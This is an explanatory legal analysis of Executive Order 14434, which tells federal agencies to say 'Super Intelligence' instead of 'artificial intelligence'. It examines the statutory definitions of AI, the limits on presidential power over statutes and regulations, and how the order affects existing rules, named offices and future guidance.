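# Executive Order 14434: its legal effect on statutes, contracts and the federal definition of AI

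## How federal law defined artificial intelligence before the order

President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026. He directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The new term covers the same technologies, because the President gave it the scope of an existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence (AI). Earlier regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order also started a 60-day task to draft a federal definition for use in legislation.

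The order's effect on the law depends on what kind of text contains each definition of AI and who can amend that text. By September 2026 Congress had enacted two general definitions of AI, and presidents and agencies had borrowed from both.

### Statutes, regulations, orders and guidance

A statute is a law made by Congress. A bill normally becomes law when both houses pass it and the President signs it, or when two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Only the Constitution ranks above statutes, and only Congress can change their wording. An office of the House of Representatives arranges the permanent statutes by subject in the United States Code, so "15 U.S.C. 9401(3)" means title 15 (commerce and trade), section 9401, paragraph 3. Some provisions, including one of the two AI definitions, have no section number of their own and appear in the Code as notes to another section. These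 provisions have the same legal force as numbered sections.

A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under a power that a statute gives it. The agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then publishes the final text in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. A regulation binds people and companies outside government, but a court will set it aside if it contradicts the statute behind it. Amending or repealing a regulation normally requires the same procedure. Agencies have also had less say over unclear statutory words since 2024, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of them. The Court accepted in the same decision that a statute may expressly give an agency the job of defining a term, so *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues,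 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave such definitions to agencies. But where Congress has written the definition itself, an agency applying that statute has little room to substitute another.

An executive order is a signed, published instruction from the President to the executive branch. Its force comes from the Constitution or a statute, and it cannot amend an Act of Congress. It also cannot repeal a regulation that an agency made by the statutory procedure, so the President can only direct the agency to start changing it. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed in January 2025 to clear away the previous administration's AI policy, allows for these limits. Under the text in the Federal Register (2025), agency heads must suspend, revise or rescind earlier actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law",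 or propose doing so. When the action is a regulation, a proposal is often as far as an agency can go at first. The order's closing provisions state that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. Executive orders are also easy to undo. Before signing Order 14179, Trump had revoked the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Joe Biden's main order on AI.

Guidance is less formal and includes the memoranda, circulars, manuals and web pages in which an agency explains how it reads the law or how it wants work done. It cannot bind the public by itself, but it can matter a good deal inside the government because memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, direct how other agencies work. OMB can also replace a memorandum quickly. In Executive Order 14179, the President gave OMB 60 days to revise two AI memoranda to match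 the new policy, and OMB issued their replacements on 3 April 2025.

If these texts conflict, the statute prevails over the other three, and a regulation prevails over guidance. An executive order also overrides guidance, but it can change most regulations only through the agencies that issued them.

### The Title 15 definition

The definition that matters most for Executive Order 14434 comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. The Act set up a programme to coordinate AI research across defence and civilian agencies. The definition is at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) ("the Title 15 definition"). Its two sentences are quoted below from the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter.

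The first sentence opens with "a machine-based system". This phrase doesn't specify a technique, so a system can qualify with or without neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI.

Next, the system must work "for a given set of human-defined objectives", so a person must have set the goal. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nathan Walker objects that this phrase fails to capture how AI agents increasingly define their own intentions. Margaret Mitchell, writing there about a later international text, probably answers this objection. A system asked for a sandwich may work out for itself that it needs to fetch bread, but a person still set the goal. On that reading, most agents still meet the definition.

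The definition also requires that the system "can" make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Because of the word "can", a system counts if it is able to produce these outputs, even when it is not producing them. "Influencing" is also broad, since a forecast that leads someone to carry an umbrella has influenced a real environment.

In the second sentence Congress described how such systems work. They use inputs from machines and from people to do three things:

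- (A) perceive real and virtual environments;
- (B) turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner";
- (C) use "model inference", that is, run the model, to put together options for information or action.

A program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand for a grid operator is AI under Title 15. Engineers give it the objective of keeping the forecasting error small. It takes in meter readings and weather data (step A), fits a statistical model to them without anyone writing the rules by hand (step B), and runs the model to produce figures the operator can act on (step C). A tax program that applies a table of rates typed in by a programmer arguably meets the definition's first sentence, because it makes recommendations towards a goal that people set. But it fails at step B because it builds no model from its inputs.

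A court would probably read the two sentences together and require all three steps, because the first sentence alone would cover nearly every program that gives advice. The second sentence could also be read as only describing AI systems, without setting a test, since the word "means" appears only in the first.

The definition sets no minimum level of capability, so it covers both a spam filter that learns from examples and the most powerful model of 2026. In Title 15, AI is a wider category than machine learning, which Congress defined separately at paragraph 11 as an application of AI in which systems learn and improve from data or experience "without being explicitly programmed".

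Most of the first sentence follows, almost word for word, a recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019 with American support. Congress replaced the OECD's final sentence, about systems having varying levels of autonomy, with the three steps. The OECD revised its definition in 2024 to refer more explicitly to the generation of content, partly in response to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Congress has not changed its version.

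The definition applies only "in this chapter", meaning chapter 119 of title 15, which contains the 2020 Act. The Act's text does not apply it to any other statute, although Walker describes the Act as an attempt at a unified federal definition, and that may well have been the aim.

### The section 238(g) definition

Congress had already defined AI once, in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. Section 238 concerned the Department of Defense's own AI work, including the appointment of a senior official to coordinate it. Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an analysis with the Act's name as its title, explains the breadth of the definition by that purpose: it had to give one department a common vocabulary for planning and budgeting across very different projects. It has five parts, which in paraphrase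 are:

1. A system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or one that learns from experience and gets better with data.
2. A system, in software, hardware or some other form, that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
3. A system "designed to think or act like a human", with neural networks and cognitive architectures (software models of how a mind works) among the examples.
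4. A set of techniques, machine learning for instance, meant to approximate a cognitive task.
5. A system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

The definition's five parts overlap heavily. Dalton reads the first three as descriptions of what a system does and the fourth as a description of methods, and traces the fifth to the "rational agent" of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. Dalton objects that the parts have no boundaries: it is unclear how much human oversight is "significant", and the fourth part could arguably include basic statistical models or systems that follow hand-written rules. The courts have done little to settle such questions. This vagueness hardly matters for a budget line, where the worst outcome is that some ordinary software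 gets counted as AI, but it matters more in a text that imposes duties on whoever uses AI.

Congress seems not to have meant this wording to be final, because in the same section it directed the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by 13 August 2019. Aftergood (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS*, reported that December that the Secretary had not done so. That left the five-part definition Congress had supplied for the purposes of section 238.

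### Where the two definitions part

The most important difference is that Title 15 defines what artificial intelligence "means", while section 238(g) lists what it "includes". Lawyers ordinarily read "means" as closing a definition and "includes" as leaving it open, so a system that fits none of the five parts of section 238(g) might still be AI under that section. Fitting any one of those parts is enough, whereas a system under Title 15 has to satisfy every element. The second and third parts of section 238(g) also compare systems with human beings. Title 15 makes no such comparison, a change that Walker counts as an improvement.

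Suppose an agency uses an image generator, a neural network that only draws pictures from typed descriptions. It clearly falls under the first part of section 238(g) because it learned from a very large set of images, and there is a good argument that it falls under the third and fourth parts as well.

It is harder to say whether the Title 15 definition covers generative AI. In ordinary English, a drawing of a lighthouse is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, and the definition does not use the verb "generate". The OECD later added "content" to the outputs listed in its own definition, which suggests that its members thought the list was at least unclear. Walker, in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, argues that the Title 15 definition covers generative systems anyway, because generation relies on predictive modelling and the definition's three steps describe how the models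 learn. Executive Order 14110 gives this argument some support. Biden's drafters adopted the Title 15 definition, defined an "AI model" as a component that implements AI technology, and then defined generative AI as a class of AI models, so they plainly thought the definition covered it. But this was a presidential reading in an order that is no longer in force, and it would not bind a court.

The definition depends only on what a system can do. A general-purpose chatbot can recommend a restaurant or predict an election, so it qualifies even if writing poems does not count. Walker's argument is needed only to cover systems that produce content and do nothing else.

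### How the definitions spread

Later texts mostly cite one of these definitions rather than add a third. Under Executive Order 14179, AI "has the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)". Executive Order 14110 had earlier cited the same paragraph and repeated its text almost unchanged. By Walker's count, Biden and Trump put the Title 15 definition into six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. Trump used it again in September 2026 to set the scope of "Super Intelligence".

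Borrowing a definition in this way does not extend the reach of the chapter it comes from. When a President adopts the Title 15 wording for an order, the wording governs that order on the President's authority, and revoking the order leaves the statute unchanged. The effect on the order if Congress amends the statutory definition is less clear. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court restated the traditional rule for statutes, under which a reference to a specific section normally adopts the text as it stood when the reference was enacted, without later amendments. Whether a court would treat an executive order the same way is uncertain, but drafters can avoid the problem by stating which version they mean.

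The section 238(g) definition has been used just as widely. Trump used it "as a reference point" in the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), on the government's own use of AI, and left OMB to add further definitions as needed. He signed that order on 3 December 2020, four weeks before the Title 15 definition became law, which explains why he used the older one. But Congress also chose the older definition in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, a statute on how agencies use and acquire AI, when both were available.

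OMB also used the section 238(g) definition in its 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, and added four notes on how to read it. The first note expressly includes generative AI, so the image generator counts as AI under the memorandum. Another excludes systems whose behaviour rests only on rules written by people, such as the tax program. Under the remaining two, a system's technical simplicity and degree of autonomy are irrelevant. The notes address the vagueness Dalton complains about fairly directly, but they are guidance that applies to the memorandum and does not alter the statute.

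The companion memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), also relies on section 238(g), but indirectly. It takes the term "AI system" from the 2022 Act, which takes "artificial intelligence" from that section. The Act also makes an exception for any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. Trump had made nearly the same exception, with the same examples, in Executive Order 13960. Congress later put it into the Act, and Vought then included it in the memorandum.

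In January 2025 the President used the Title 15 definition in an order, and in April his budget office used the section 238(g) definition in the two memoranda that followed from it. Walker calls the references to section 238(g) in M-25-21 and the 2022 Act incorrect. The criticism has some merit as policy, because agencies would find one definition easier to work with than two. But the references seem legally sound, because section 238(g) was still in force, Congress had chosen it for the statute that M-25-22 carries out, and the President had adopted the Title 15 wording only for the purposes of his order.

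There were other federal definitions too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, based its widely used 2023 risk management framework on the OECD's 2019 text. Congress had also defined a "foundational artificial intelligence model" in another note in title 10, which covers the armed forces. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* reported that the government had no official definition of AI yet. In 2025, long after the Title 15 definition took effect, the Service still listed several statutory definitions and raised the possibility that Congress might enact a common one. Congress had not done so when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, and the United States had never had a single federal definition of AI before then.

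## What the order of 29 September 2026 says

Trump proposed renaming AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) earlier in September 2026. On 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios (formally the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, or APST), spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on "artificial intelligence and international security". He argued against new international governance structures that could hold back innovation. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) treats the speech as an outline of the administration's approach to SI. On 29 September, nearly two dozen technology executives discussed the risks of AI over lunch at the White House. Trump signed the order a few hours later, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

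### Authority and stated reasons

The White House's official posting, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), opens with the standard formula that the President acts under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America". The formula names no particular statute, whereas an order imposing sanctions normally cites the emergency powers Act that Congress passed for that purpose. Trump relied on a President's general power to supervise the executive branch, which extends to the people who work in it but not to the public.

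Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), a news agency report, quotes the order's reasons most fully. Trump argues that American developers have outgrown a 70-year-old framework. (Four researchers coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College.) He says that today's frontier systems, meaning the most capable models, not only "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" but also "amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and other fields, and that the government's vocabulary should reflect this.

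Even if all of this is true, it justifies renaming only the most capable systems. Trump applied the new name to everything that Title 15 calls artificial intelligence, including spam filters. Politico's reporters gave a different motive. In a sentence quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), they described an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Neither explanation has much legal weight. A court may consider an order's stated purpose when an instruction is unclear, but the purpose itself does not require anyone to do anything.

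### The policy sentence

The central sentence sets a policy for the whole executive branch. "To the maximum extent permitted by law", the branch "shall use" the new terms instead of the old ones and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old ones "in any applicable setting".

The opening phrase, about the maximum extent permitted by law, is common in executive orders. It requires officials to carry out the order as far as they lawfully can and to stop where a statute requires something else. The federal appeals court in Washington read a similar phrase this way in *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), a case about union agreements on federally funded building projects. The phrase does not make every order lawful, however. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), another appeals court ruled against an order on withholding federal grants from cities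 despite similar wording, because the order plainly commanded something the President had no power to do.

The renaming order looks much more like the order in *Allbaugh*. No statute dictates the words used in most government letters, so an agency can usually obey easily. But Congress created and named the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. An official writing to its members may call their subject Super Intelligence, but has no power to rename the committee.

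"Will not acknowledge" is the strangest wording in the order. Read broadly, it would require officials to treat documents that use the old term as if they did not exist. But if a journalist asked NASA for its records on "artificial intelligence", NASA would have to search for them, because the Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to process any request that reasonably describes the records wanted, whichever term it uses. NASA staff would need to search for the old term anyway, since nearly every record from before September 2026 uses it, though their reply could still say "Super Intelligence" throughout.

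A narrower reading, which seems better, is that officials should not adopt the old term themselves or treat it as the government's name for the technology. The more specific instructions to agencies concern the documents they write, and Wiley Rein's summary of the directives includes no duty to reject other people's documents. Trump also limited the sentence to an "applicable setting", a vague phrase that still implies the policy does not apply in some settings.

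### Which documents change

Agencies must use the new terms in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. Wiley Rein describes the change as prospective and expects the new wording to spread to guidance, policy statements and procurement documents.

The order exempts regulations, presidential actions, contracts and grants issued before it, along with technical documents and historical records. It does not rewrite these texts, though they can still be changed later through the usual procedures.

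The exemption for presidential actions leaves the term "AI" in some recent orders. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer. That instruction keeps its wording and remains in force. But if the Attorney General writes to prosecutors about it in November, the letter is new official correspondence and should say "SI". Prosecutors can still follow the instruction, because "SI" has no separate legal meaning in the criminal statutes the order lists.

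The exemption also covers regulations that an agency has already issued, which implies that the policy applies to future ones as far as the underlying statute allows. Web pages are harder to classify, since an agency may still be editing a page it published years ago. NASA treats such pages as covered by the policy. Its page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), first published in May 2024 and updated in November 2026, cites the order by number and states that the agency is updating its communications to include the new term.

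Trump had taken a similar approach in Executive Order 14347, of September 2025. He allowed the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War in correspondence, public communications and non-statutory documents, while the statutory name remained controlling. He also asked for proposals within 60 days on making the change permanent. The main difference is that the 2025 order allowed the department to use a second name, whereas the 2026 order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows it.

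Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, groups the order with Trump's renaming of a gulf and a lake. The actions are politically similar, but the law is different. Congress had already given the Secretary of the Interior and a federal naming board the job of standardising place names for government use, so Trump could use a statutory procedure when he renamed the Gulf of Mexico in January 2025. There is no equivalent board for the names of technologies.

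### The borrowed definition

For the order's purposes, SI covers the same technologies as the Title 15 definition of artificial intelligence. The electricity demand forecasting program described earlier, which was AI on 28 September, is SI in a report written on 30 September. The tax program that applies a typed-in table of rates probably counts as neither. According to Wiley Rein, the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

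This makes the new term easy to misread. Researchers have long used "superintelligence", one word, for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Trump's "Super Intelligence", two capitalised words, has no capability threshold, so an agency that reports 40 uses of it may be describing ordinary programs. A summary published with Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the order's new term as "superintelligence".

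The government's other definition creates a smaller problem. Memorandum M-25-21, which the order does not change, uses section 238(g), so the image generator from the previous section counts as AI under the memorandum but only arguably under Title 15. If an agency now lists the generator in a new report, the policy sentence suggests that it should just replace "AI" with "SI". On a strict reading of the borrowed definition, the agency would first have to decide whether Title 15 covers the generator. Most agencies will presumably just replace the term. The choice matters little as long as the memorandum's own definition determines which systems its rules cover.

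The Free Press Journal describes the use of Title 15 as temporary. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to submit proposed legislative language for a federal definition of SI and recommend to the President how to carry it out.

### Who has to comply

The instruction applies to executive departments and agencies. These include the fifteen cabinet departments and agencies outside them, such as NASA, whose head the President appoints and can dismiss. The instruction does not apply to Congress, the courts, state governments or private companies, so they may keep writing "AI". So may analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress.

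It is less certain whether the order covers independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress set up with several members and some protection from presidential control. Neither Wiley Rein nor the Free Press Journal mentions a clause that includes or excludes them, so the answer depends on the order's general wording.

The order's wording probably includes independent regulatory agencies. Its policy sentence refers to "the executive branch" without qualification, and the definition of "agency" in the federal information-policy statutes expressly includes them. Presidents who want to exclude these agencies generally say so explicitly. Biden, for example, excluded them from the definition of "agency" in Executive Order 14110, then encouraged them to act on their own authority. Trump has also taken a much wider view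 of presidential control, and in Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 he asserted supervision over the independent agencies as part of the executive branch.

The opposing argument is about the President's power over these agencies. For decades, Presidents often asked them to follow executive orders rather than commanding them to, out of respect for the independence Congress had given them. A commission that wanted to keep writing "AI" could cite that practice. But this would be an odd subject for a constitutional dispute, because changing a word on a website does not interfere with a commission's decisions about markets or mergers.

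Compliance within the executive branch depends on ordinary management, in which the President can instruct an agency head, who can instruct the staff. Trump's orders usually end, as Executive Order 14179 does, by stating that they create no enforceable rights, so a citizen who finds "AI" in an agency's letter would have no grounds to sue.

The other general provisions that close his orders hardly vary either. In Executive Order 14409 they preserve "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency" and the functions of OMB's director. In a renaming order, preserving agency authority protects an official whom a statute requires to publish something about "artificial intelligence" by name. Preserving the OMB director's functions is relevant to Kratsios's draft because OMB normally reviews legislation that the executive branch proposes to Congress.

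### Publication in the Federal Register

The order's citation, 91 Fed. Reg. 63129, means volume 91, page 63129 of the Federal Register. The Register usually publishes an order within a few days of signing. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Register published it on 5 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). His order on state AI laws, signed on 11 December 2025, appeared five days later. At a similar interval, Order 14434 would have appeared in the first days of October 2026.

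Agencies did not have to wait for publication, because an executive order binds the officials it addresses from the moment of signing unless the President sets a later date. Publication serves other purposes, which Congress set out in chapter 15 of title 44. According to the notice on the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only the official edition gives legal notice to the public and "judicial notice" to the courts. Judicial notice means that a judge accepts the printed text without asking either side to prove it. Under section 1507, publication also creates a presumption that the President duly issued the document and that the printed copy matches the original. Anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence.

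Legal notice matters most when a document imposes duties on the public, because the government generally cannot enforce an unpublished document against a person who did not know about it. Notice matters less for Order 14434, which is arguably effective only against federal agencies and their staff. Congress does not require such orders to be published, though the Federal Register prints most of them anyway.

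An executive order keeps the same legal rank after it is published and after it is later included in title 3 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects presidential documents each year.

### The industry accord

Technology executives signed a separate SI accord, a voluntary framework for self-regulation, on the same day. News coverage often put the two together. For example, the headline of *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) pairs the renaming with the phrase "as tech leaders agree to self-police". But *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) expressly calls the accord separate from the order.

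Trump issued the order under his authority as President, and federal officials must follow it. The executives agreed to the accord on behalf of their companies, and because it is voluntary, the government cannot enforce it as a regulation. According to a Deadline report that Political Wire quotes, Trump praised the accord as "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. A company that broke a public promise might still face a claim under the general law against deceptive business practices, which predates both documents.

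The accord fits a wider policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which Vice President JD Vance supported at the same event, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The order does not regulate these companies. A company can decline to sign the accord and keep calling its product artificial intelligence without breaching Executive Order 14434, and the order does not require even the signatories to change their vocabulary.

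## Why existing statutes and regulations keep their meaning

Every federal statute and regulation that mentioned "artificial intelligence" on 28 September 2026 had the same wording and meaning on 30 September. This is because Trump chose to leave older documents alone and, in any case, had no power to change statutes.

The first reason depends on the President, who can change his mind. Trump could amend his own earlier orders and tell agencies to start rewriting their regulations, as he did in Executive Order 14179, but he could not amend a statute such as 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Wiley Rein's alert on the order draws the same distinction. It says existing documents stay as they are until "future Executive or agency action or public law" changes them, and a public law is an Act of Congress. Stanciuc takes the phrase about the extent permitted by law as an admission that the order "may not reach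 very far". This is true of statutes, but the order still applies to a very large number of letters, reports and web pages.

### The limit on presidential power

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal laws. The leading case on what power this leaves the President is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute authorised this. In 1947, while writing a law on labour disputes, Congress had considered and rejected giving the government a similar power. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three.

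Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court starts from the rule that a President's power must come from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman could point to no Act, and being commander in chief did not allow him to seize factories at home to settle a labour dispute. He also could not rely on his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, which in Black's view "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker". Under the Constitution, a President takes part in lawmaking by recommending bills and by signing or vetoing them. Kratsios's 60-day drafting task is well within the power to recommend.

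Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson argued that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the President acts against what Congress has decided. Congress has mostly been silent about the words used in government press releases, and choosing them looks like ordinary management of the President's own staff. But if Trump tried to replace the Title 15 definition, his power would be at its lowest ebb, because Congress enacted that definition.

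*Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) is a closer match than *Youngstown*, where Truman seized property and did not try to edit a statute. Congress had passed a law that let the President cancel individual spending items and tax breaks after signing the bill that contained them. Bill Clinton cancelled a provision on New York's Medicaid money and a tax break meant to help farmers' cooperatives buy food-processing plants. The Supreme Court held that these cancellations amounted to amending statutes, which the President cannot do alone even with Congress's permission. So Congress could not authorise Trump to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in title 15. Under *Loper Bright*, it could pass a new statute that leaves a term for an agency to define, because the agency would then be carrying out the statute.

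Presidents can influence how officials read statutes. In Executive Order 14215 of February 2025, Trump declared that his and the Attorney General's views on questions of law are controlling for all executive branch employees. He could therefore instruct agencies to read "artificial intelligence" in Title 15 narrowly, and staff would be expected to comply until a court disagreed. Order 14434 contains no such instruction, and because SI covers whatever the Title 15 definition covers, agencies have no new reading to apply.

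A gradual change in usage would not alter the statute either. In *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided whether stock options counted as "money" under a 1937 railroad tax law. It looked at what people meant by money in 1937, because "every statute's meaning is fixed at the time of enactment", although new things may fit an old meaning. If federal officials avoided the words "artificial intelligence" for the next 20 years, a court would still give them their 2020 meaning in the 2020 Act. The case for doing so is even stronger than it was for "money", because Congress defined the term.

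### How a regulation changes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets out how agencies make rules, protects existing regulations. The constitutional argument does not protect them in the same way, because agencies write them and the President supervises most agencies. Congress defined "rule making" in the Act to include amending and repealing a rule as well as writing one. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court concluded from this that an agency must use the same procedure to change a rule as it used to issue it. The agency won because it had issued its original guidance without public comment and so could reverse it without public comment. An agency can therefore replace "AI" with "SI" in a manual without public comment, but it generally cannot do so in a regulation.

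The agency also has to give reasons for changing a regulation. In 1981 the federal road safety agency scrapped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained its decision. An agency that narrowed a regulation on AI and gave only Order 14434 as its reason would have a weak legal defense, because Trump did not ask anyone to narrow anything.

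For example, the Treasury Department's rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies, in force since January 2025, has its own definition of "AI system", adapted from the Title 15 wording. Treasury published a proposal and took comments before it issued the rule. The renaming did not change an investment fund's duty to notify Treasury of a deal under this rule. Even if a Treasury official writes to the fund about its "SI" investment, the duty still depends on whether the Chinese company's product is an "AI system" under the rule.

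Treasury could probably change the label fairly easily. Agencies may skip public comment for good cause, including when comment is "unnecessary", and they often use this exception for name changes. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington limited the "unnecessary" ground to routine matters of no consequence to industry or the public. Replacing "AI system" with "SI system" would very likely qualify if the definition stayed the same, but replacing the definition would not, because that could change which investments the rule covers.

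### An office that Congress named

In the 2020 Act, Congress also created a small White House office to coordinate federal AI research. Section 9412 of title 15 of the U.S. Code requires the director of the White House science office to set up an office "to be known as" the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, and the Act's definitions use the same name. The president has instructed the director, Kratsios, to stop using the old term, but the statute requires him to run an office whose name contains it.

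The statute prevails, as it does for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. The office keeps its legal name and must use it wherever its identity matters legally, for example when it signs an agreement.

It is less clear whether Kratsios could put "National Super Intelligence Initiative Office" on the letterhead as a second name. Trump allowed the Department of Defense to do something similar, and no one's rights depend on the letterhead. But "to be known as" is an instruction about what people are to call the office, and a second name in everyday use could conflict with it even if every formal document used the right one. It would be safer to keep the name and change only the description around it.

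Courts do hear disputes over names that Congress has chosen. Federal judge Christopher Cooper ordered the Kennedy Center, the national performing arts centre in Washington, to remove Trump's name, and then refused the centre's request to suspend the order, according to MEAWW's *Trump suffers Kennedy Center setback as judge rejects bid*. Congress had named the building as a memorial to John F. Kennedy and also banned most additional memorials in its public areas. The case is a poor guide to the Initiative Office because the 2020 Act has no similar ban.

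### A new regulation that uses the new term

Future regulations are harder cases because the order does not exempt them. Suppose that in 2027 the National Science Foundation issues a regulation about the AI research institutes that Congress provided for in the 2020 Act. Following the order, the Foundation writes that an institute must study "Super Intelligence", but the statute says "artificial intelligence".

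If the regulation defines SI as artificial intelligence under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), the two texts have the same scope and disputes are unlikely. If it leaves SI undefined, the Foundation might tell a university that wants to study simple machine learning for spotting crop disease that its work is not advanced enough to count as SI. The university could sue, and the court would start with the statute, because the Foundation has only the power that Congress gave it. The Title 15 definition has no minimum level of capability, so the crop disease software is artificial intelligence. The court could then read the regulation consistently with the statute by giving SI the same scope, which is also how Trump defined the term.

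Since *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to defer to the Foundation if the Foundation replied that its experts understand SI to mean only the most advanced systems. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to decide questions of law, so judges must find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has held it ever since. They would give very little weight to a reading that the agency first adopted six years later to fit a new name.

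Agencies have somewhat more room to interpret their own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court may defer to an agency's reading of a regulation that is still unclear after the court has tried every ordinary means of understanding it. But in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court refused to defer to an agency's reading of a regulation that mostly repeated the statute. So if the Foundation copied the statute into a regulation and changed one word, a court would probably treat the dispute as one about the statute.

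Courts usually assume that a drafter who uses a different word means something different, unless something else explains the change. This assumption would give the university's opponents one reasonable argument, because "Super Intelligence" sounds narrower than "artificial intelligence", but the agency's reason for using the new term is well known. The argument would be stronger if the Foundation used both terms in the same regulation without explaining how they differ, which could easily happen by accident if staff updated only some paragraphs of an old text.

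Carelessly changing a term in a regulation that imposes penalties also creates a fair notice problem. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the FCC had not given them fair notice of what it prohibited. A company fined for failing to report its "SI" could argue that it understood the term in its ordinary technical sense, superintelligence, and had nothing to report. An agency can prevent this by adding a sentence that defines the term.

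### When guidance rests on section 238(g)

So far the new term has had the same scope as the old one, because Trump borrowed the Title 15 definition. Guidance that rests on section 238(g), the older and looser definition, is different. Imagine an instruction from a budget office in the Department of Defense that tells managers to report every project using "artificial intelligence, as defined in section 238(g)". Three managers have something to report:

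- One has a program that learned to forecast electricity demand on military bases.
- Another has an image generator that makes pictures for training manuals.
- The third has a flight simulator in which a computer-controlled enemy pilot follows a model of human decision-making that programmers wrote by hand.

All three projects are AI under section 238(g). The forecaster and the image generator learned from data, and the simulated pilot is a "cognitive architecture", which section 238(g) gives as an example of a system designed to think or act like a human.

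The office now has to update its instruction. It could write "Super Intelligence, meaning artificial intelligence as defined in section 238(g)". If it writes only "Super Intelligence", a manager who looks up the term will find the order and, through it, the Title 15 definition.

| Project | Original instruction | New term, section 238(g) definition | New term, order's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
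| Demand forecaster | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Image generator | Covered | Covered | Arguable |
| Simulated pilot | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |

The scope stays the same if the office keeps the reference to section 238(g). If the office drops it, even without intending to change the scope, the definition probably no longer covers the simulated pilot, because people wrote its model by hand and the Title 15 definition describes systems that build their models "through analysis in an automated manner". Whether the definition still covers the image generator becomes arguable.

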